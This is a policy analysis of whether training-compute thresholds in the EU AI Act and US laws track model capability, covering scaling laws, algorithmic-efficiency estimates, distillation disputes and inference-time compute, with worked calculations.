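The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that uses the new powers has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Checking training compute on paper would take little of their time. An engineer needs perhaps a dozen inputs, two short calculations and a reply to any follow-up questions. If each check took one person a week, checking 20 models a year would take less than half of that person's time.

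A capability evaluation takes more people with rarer skills than checking a compute figure. To test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous virus, the AI Office needs specialists in those fields, a way to run the model many times, and enough time to try different approaches. For outside help, the European Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluating AI agents, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on model testing, among other things. The testers may also have to repeat much of the work when the company updates the model, whereas an update only adds its own training to the compute total.

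Officials can review a model's training compute without using the model, but evaluating its capabilities requires a working copy, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

Checking compute loses much of its advantage over testing the model if officials want proof of the reported figure, not just evidence that it is consistent. They would have to inspect job records, question cloud companies and perhaps visit data centres in other countries, which could easily take as long as testing. The audit could also be more intrusive than testing. An evaluator can do a good deal through the interface customers use, but a compute auditor learns the model's size, the amount of training data and the cluster's layout, which many developers no longer publish.

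## How closely does training compute track capability?

Among models released at about the same time, training compute predicts average performance across many tests fairly well, but it predicts any single skill less well. The relationship also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, but estimates of the difference vary widely.

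### What scaling laws predict

Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them two years later. Their version, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take as their starting point, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data.

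Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the law also relates compute to loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found values of roughly 0.3 for α and β. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of about 3.2. Both error terms then shrink by a factor of 3.2^0.3, or about 1.4, which removes only about 30 percent of the avoidable error.

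The scaling laws hold for a given way of training, and the early advice on how to train was wrong. Kaplan's group recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, whereas Hoffmann's found that parameters and data should grow together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the mistake partly to small test models and uncounted parameters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the correction cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models. If two developers used the same amount of compute on such models but one followed the older advice, the difference in loss could be as large as if the other had used two to four times as much compute.

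Scaling laws predict how accurately a model will predict text. They do not directly predict whether it can find a software flaw or plan an experiment. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, contains an example of the difference between text prediction and performance on a task. It compares two of the company's models before post-training, V4.1-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash was better at predicting text from DeepSeek's internal documents, code and research material, but on a test of short factual questions it answered only 42 percent correctly, against 55 percent for V4-Pro.

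There is strong evidence that training compute tracks loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed the errors that about 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, made on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of annotated text. The models' training compute varied by a factor of more than 100 million. A formula based on each model's size, data and date explained about 91 percent of the variation in results that the researchers had not used to fit it. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement over the period to larger models and data sets, and the rest to better methods.

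### Broad scores and single tasks

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on two difficult tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores were about 12 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which has competition problems, scores were about 17 points higher for each tenfold increase, but they were much more scattered. The data excluded many of the strongest models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

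By this trend, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP should score only about 6 points lower on GPQA Diamond than a model at the EU threshold. A better training method can make up that difference. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones trained with the same compute. A threshold can therefore separate models much more reliably when their training compute differs by a factor of 100 than when it differs by a factor of 3.

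A single test is also useful only for a limited range of models, since weak ones all fail it and strong ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50 percent. The method does not use training compute, so researchers can compare its results with compute without arguing in a circle.

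Averaging over many tests removes some of the noise. The combined score explained 85 percent of the variation between models in the length of the tasks they could complete, where length is the time people take to do a task, on a logarithmic scale. The median single benchmark, among those with enough data, explained 62 percent.

But the average can hide large differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI also found that the median correlation between single benchmarks and that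 index was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the lowest was 0.46. Even these correlations are inflated, because the index is built from the same benchmarks.

Legislators worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into networks or designing a virus. A developer can strengthen one of these by choosing different training data, without changing the number of operations that a compute threshold counts.

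OpenAI's models show that ranking models by training compute can fail even for broad capability. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the second improvement was larger than the first. Yet according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

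Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises when developers improve the model's design, training method or data. Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency has quadrupled since 2023, a model trained today with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. It should perform like a 2023 model trained with twice the EU threshold, although its actual training compute is half the threshold.

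To estimate how fast efficiency grows, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added time to the scaling law. They assumed that each parameter and each token of data becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year, then estimated the percentages that best fit their 231 models. Because compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, the two growth rates add. Suppose better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months. Effective compute then grows by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 of a doubling per month, so it doubles every eight months.

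Their actual result was close to that. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Anson Ho's February 2026 Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a much wider interval for the same study after an update to the data. It runs from 1.5 to 64 times less compute per year, or a halving time of about 20 months down to two months.

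The method also assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. The developers with the most compute may also have better techniques, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and technique. Ho acknowledges researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

### What the halving time means for a threshold fixed in 2023

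If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 8 months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, because a tenfold fall takes log2(10), or about 3.3, halvings. If it halves every 16 months, the same fall takes about 53 months.

EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. With a halving time of 8 months, a developer could have reached the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model from that month with only 10^24 FLOP by March 2026. With a halving time of 16 months, this would not happen until May 2028. For December 2026, three years after the agreement, the two assumptions give

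10^25 / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP and 10^25 / 2^(36/16) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

In both cases, a developer could now match a model that would have been at the threshold in 2023 and stay well below it.

Some newer estimates show the compute needed for a given capability falling much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their combined capability scores and found that it falls by a factor of about six a year, with a range from 2 to 50 across families of models. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher measured how little compute later models needed to match the first model to reach each level of capability. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year. When Scher weighted the levels by judgement, the average was about 60.

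A commenter on the LessWrong version of the article objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The objection is a good one for measuring how fast the best methods improve. But a regulator also needs to know how soon a model below the threshold can match one above it, and for that an inefficient first model counts as much as any other.

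Two experimental studies found slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a factor of 1.57 a year. They trained small models using published methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

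The table applies each central estimate to the three years since December 2023. The last column gives the compute that would now be needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at that time.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patel and Han** | 1.57× | 18 months | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| **Gundlach and colleagues** | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
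| **Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues** | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| **Ho, Denain and colleagues** | 6× | 5 months | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| **Anson Ho's best guess** | 10× | 4 months | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| **Scher, median** | 16× | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| **Scher, weighted average** | 60× | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

The bottom of the table is not believable as a forecast. A single A100 chip at peak speed would perform 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in less than two days, and nobody can train a model comparable to GPT-4 that way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own estimate, which assumes slower progress. Extended over nine years, their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they never saw even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also found no convincing evidence that developers can make extremely small models perform like very large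 ones.

The estimates also don't all measure the same thing. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold each year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. His estimate includes gains from post-training, which Patel and Han leave out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds that estimates can agree by coincidence. It compares three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of using a model and mostly reflects distillation.

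Even the slowest rate in the table, Patel and Han's, is enough to cause problems for a threshold, because at that rate the figure falls by almost a factor of four in three years.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better methods help every model equally, in which case a university with a few hundred chips would benefit as much as OpenAI. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. Their combined gain over an older type of network, the LSTM, was 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

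The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the amounts of compute common in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. They estimate that this switch and correcting Kaplan's advice account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes matter more in larger training runs, so developers with more compute have benefited most.

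The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. They did not test data sets, but Patel and Han did, and found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

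Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that differences in their design could explain so large a gain. Better data, including text written by stronger models, could account for some of it. The rest may come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as developers increased their compute.

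If gains depend on scale, that is reassuring about very small models but much less so about models just below the threshold. A developer using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would benefit from nearly all of these improvements. The two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified were also available before the EU chose its threshold, so gains may not continue at the historical rate. Progress since then would have to come from other sources, such as data, and a count of operations does not measure data quality.

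### DeepSeek's models below 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model below the EU threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operation formula gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models such as GPT-4o.

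DeepSeek-V3 also fits the halving-time calculation. GPT-4 appeared 21 months earlier and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 halved every 8 months, it should have fallen to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, almost exactly what DeepSeek used. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative. DeepSeek-V3 also did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests, which suggests progress was somewhat faster than the 8-month halving time implies.

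According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used them to teach the final model. The European Commission's method counts this compute too, so V4-Pro is above the threshold if these steps added more than about 3 percent. They very likely did, since post-training made up about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1.

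The smaller V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, a quarter of the threshold. DeepSeek reports that the model reasons about as well when given more time to think as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading models of late 2025. It does worse on factual knowledge and on the most complex tasks that require a model to act on its own.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. It uses up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pre-training used at most 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro's. DeepSeek says that before post-training it performs fully on par with its predecessors. That is generous, because in the company's own results it beat V4-Pro on only 4 of 16 text benchmarks. However, it was within three points of V4-Pro on another seven, and its worst result was on factual questions.

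In both comparisons, the models with less compute lost more in knowledge than in reasoning. DeepSeek also says V4.1-Flash trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. If a dangerous project depends on such knowledge, training compute may track a model's ability to help with it more closely than average scores suggest. But a model that can search the internet may need less stored knowledge.

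DeepSeek's own tests may overstate its models' capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek had estimated a lag of three to six months for reasoning. By CAISI's estimate, a developer could match the best performance of August 2025 with pre-training compute just below the EU threshold.

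Under the AI Act's relative definition, a model eight months behind the leading models arguably does not have high-impact capabilities. But any ability that was dangerous in August 2025 is still dangerous when a cheaper model acquires it.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The paper, which Cohere summarised for policymakers, argued that legislators cannot rely on a fixed compute threshold because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, new model designs and improvements after pre-training can all raise capability with little or no extra training compute, and some models even get worse at particular tasks as compute grows.

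Cohere's main examples are small models that beat large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with about 22 times as many parameters. Comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on only 3.5 trillion. Training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, or about five times as much. Both totals are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the EU would have treated the two models alike.

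The objection that the thresholds are arbitrary is stronger. Cohere contrasts them with the birth weight below which doctors consider a newborn at risk, which is based on research directly linking low birth weight to harm. No comparable research shows that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Legislators chose figures near or above the largest training runs of the time because nobody yet understood what models trained with that much compute could do.

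In a direct reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given risk, but they expect this to happen gradually. They also think the critique misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which they see as a first filter. The exact level of a first filter does need less justification than a limit on what companies may build, but the AI Act attaches heavier duties to its threshold than a first filter would carry.

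Another reply is that efficiency gains also help the largest training runs. Suppose one developer uses 10^27 FLOP, another uses 8 × 10^24, and both have methods 20 times as efficient as those of 2023. Their effective compute is 2 × 10^28 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the first developer still has 125 times as much as the second. Training compute can therefore still identify the leaders, and if the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the lead may widen. Erben, Negele and colleagues use similar reasoning when they recommend using thresholds only to pick out the most advanced models.

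Even if compute is a good way to rank models, a fixed threshold does not rank them. As the largest training runs grow, more models far from the frontier pass 10^25 FLOP and become false positives under the AI Act's relative definition. Meanwhile, models below the threshold gain abilities that only the leading models had in 2023. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives but increase the false negatives.

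The EU can partly correct those false negatives because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it matches the leading models. No official can do this under the US state laws. But the Commission would first need to test the model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. A model only as dangerous as the leading models of 2023 might also not qualify.

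## What do distillation and inference-time compute do to the measure?

Distillation and inference-time compute both make a model more capable while barely changing the training compute that the law counts. Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), so much of the computation behind the student's abilities may have gone into the teacher. Inference-time compute is the computation a finished model uses when it runs, for instance to reason at length before answering. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use both, since a distilled model is cheaper to run and a model that reasons for longer usually gives better answers.

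### How a student learns from a teacher

In pre-training, a model predicts each next token of a text and learns from the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's output instead. The simplest way is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them like any other text. A developer that runs the teacher itself can also record the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

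loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a textbook supplies only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 95 percent, Sydney 3 percent and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns which wrong answers are near misses. It gets more information from each token and needs fewer of them.

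Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text, but that text can include worked reasoning. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, training on all of them would take only about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or six millionths of the 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba had already used to train the model.

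### One student, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, itself trained on 15 trillion tokens, scores every token. The student's training compute then depends on whether the developer includes the compute used for the teacher's scoring and for the teacher's own training.

| What the total includes | Added compute | Total |
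|---|---|---|
| **Student's training** | 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| **Also the teacher's scoring** | 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| **Also the teacher's training** | 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The largest total is more than 700 times the smallest and is the only one above the EU threshold. Regulators leave out the teacher's own training, even though the student could not have learned from the teacher without it. If a company distilled a hundred models from this teacher, counting the teacher's training each time would add 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP that never took place.

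The middle total also depends on how strictly the developer filters the teacher's output. If the developer keeps only one in a hundred of the tokens the teacher generates, the teacher's share rises to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, although the student still trains on a trillion tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues conclude that no consistent figure exists for the compute behind a piece of synthetic data.

### How close students come to their teachers

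DeepSeek published a good test case in May 2025. It trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by an updated version of its own R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Readers can use the model card to compare the resulting model with the updated R1 and with Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-8B. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

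| Test | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's student | Teacher (R1-0528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** | 76.0% | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| **AIME 2025** | 67.3% | 76.3% | 87.5% |
| **GPQA Diamond (science)** | 62.0% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

The student came within about 5 points of its teacher on the older competition and 11 points on the newer one, but trailed by 20 points on science questions. It did no better on science than Alibaba's version, so the teacher's reasoning had improved the student's mathematics without giving it more knowledge. Similarly, DeepSeek's smaller V4 models lost more on factual questions than on reasoning.

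Distillation can also take much less compute than the alternatives. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, also from May 2025, describes two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model to 67.6 percent on AIME 2024. Distillation from a larger model took 1,800 chip-hours and brought it to 74.4 percent, so a regulator who ranked the two results by compute would put the lower-scoring one first.

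The gains are largest on narrow tasks. Erben, Negele and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which extra training on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent. The extra training took about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. They add that such small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem.

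Evidence from 2026 is less direct because it compares companies' models instead of one student model with its teacher. In April, for example, CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. American security agencies say the company had by then been collecting answers from leading American models for more than a year.

### The dispute over American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the prompts concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers, which let it serve as a reward model for the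 companies' reinforcement learning. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models, but objected that the companies had violated its terms and regional restrictions.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had significantly cut the time and money needed to train a leading model.

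China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

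The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's published methods, such as its mixture-of-experts designs, give some support to the second view. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, so the accusation suits its interests. But the accusation is also specific, since Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named laboratories and even to individual researchers.

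Training compute cannot settle the argument. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they contained 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token could train on all of them with about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. That figure would be the same however much the exchanges contributed to the model's ability. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, far too few to teach a model much about the world, though possibly enough to improve how it reasons.

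Anthropic also argues that observers wrongly credit these companies' progress to innovation. If Anthropic is right, some estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too high, because they treat a capable model with little training compute as evidence of better methods when another company did part of the computation.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

The count does include the compute a developer spends on reinforcement learning, but one FLOP of reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one FLOP of pre-training.

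DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training made up 20 percent of R1's total, it added roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 4.1 × 10^24. According to DeepSeek's report on R1, the model scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 39.2 percent for V3, and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 59.1. In Denain's comparison of compute and test scores, a gain of 12 points on GPQA Diamond went with ten times as much training compute, whereas R1 gained that much with about a quarter more. Part of R1's gain came from inference-time compute, however, because it writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

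Other developers' shares vary widely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Further growth would then require a much larger total budget, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

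The same article explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the better model. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The tenfold figure is rough, because Epoch AI based it on limited data and the saving differs from test to test.

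OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but that would have taken more time and more experiments, and its competitors were close. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The compute saving applied only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

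This reversal matters for any threshold that falls between the two models, as the American figure of 10^26 FLOP may. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post in tmychow's personal newsletter, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for GPT-4. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 also did, California's definition of a frontier model would include GPT-4.5 but exclude its more capable successor.

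Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for the leading models of late 2026 fits that forecast, though he gave it in an argument about regulation, not as a measurement of any one model.

### Long reasoning, repeated sampling and scaffolds

A trained model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token therefore needs roughly 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 40 times as much. It can use those extra tokens to split a problem into steps, check a result and start again after a mistake, all without changing its parameters or its training compute.

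A user can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, which is called repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds. In practice attempts resemble one another, so the real chance is lower, and more attempts don't help if the model cannot solve the problem at all. The user also needs a way to recognise the correct attempt.

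Smaller models benefit more from a fixed budget for inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) expresses the number of attempts as k = C / 2N, where C is the inference budget per token and N the number of parameters. For the cost of one attempt by the 400-billion-parameter teacher above, its 8-billion-parameter student can make 50. The paper then adds a term to Hoffmann's scaling law:

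L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ.

The constants G and γ describe how quickly extra attempts reduce the error. The terms with N and D depend on training, while the new term depends only on use. A model's expected error therefore varies with the number of attempts, even though its training compute is fixed. The paper also predicts that developers who plan for many attempts should train smaller models on far more data than Hoffmann's group recommended.

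Agent scaffolds are programs that let a model run commands, search files, keep notes and act on the results in a loop. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 percent of the real software problems in a standard test when it only received the relevant files and wrote a fix in one go. In 2024, researchers at Princeton gave it SWE-agent, an interface for editing and testing code, and it solved 12.5 percent without any further training.

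### How much training can inference replace?

The rate at which training and inference compute can substitute for each other depends heavily on the task. One of the cleanest measurements comes from the board game Hex, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily check whether more search has helped. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex and found that ten times more training compute could replace a roughly 15-fold increase in search during play.

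Language models can trade inference compute for training compute at a good rate on problems they can already sometimes solve. In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested a small Google model on competition mathematics. On easier questions, extra inference let it beat a model about 14 times larger at the same total compute, if the models were used lightly. The larger model won on the hardest questions. It also did better under heavy use, because training happens once but the extra inference is repeated for every question.

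The benefit of extra inference also depends on whether correct answers can be identified. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let a DeepSeek coding model attempt each of a set of software problems up to 250 times. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, well above the 43 percent that the best system then achieved with a single attempt. Automatic tests could identify the correct solutions to these problems. On mathematics problems without such a check, accuracy from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the reward model is good and the task fairly easy, and that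 the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Some methods that use more compute at inference save little or no training compute. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) examines models that send each token through some of their layers more than once. After 5 billion tokens of further training, an ordinary version of a model with 0.8 billion parameters needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped one. But looping made training take 1.16 to 1.25 times as much compute, depending on the counting method, so it gave roughly no net saving in training and increased the compute needed for every token when the model was used.

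Test-time training, which updates a model's parameters for each new problem, makes the boundary between training and inference unclear. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) applied it to small models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Pre-training took 1,181 chip-hours, and test-time training took about 3,700, or 76 percent of the total. Most of the computation that changed the models' parameters took place after the stage that would normally count as training, though the share is so high partly because the researchers repeated the tests under many settings.

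Ansari writes in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more compute at inference. The measured rates make this hundredfold reduction plausible for games and for code with automatic tests, but support it much less for hard problems without a reliable check, such as planning a laboratory experiment.

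### Does use belong in a rule for developers?

Erben, Negele and colleagues think inference techniques should not count toward a threshold for developers, because the companies and people who use a model adopt them later. They would count such techniques only when a developer builds them into training. They do not rule out a measure that combines training and inference compute for other purposes.

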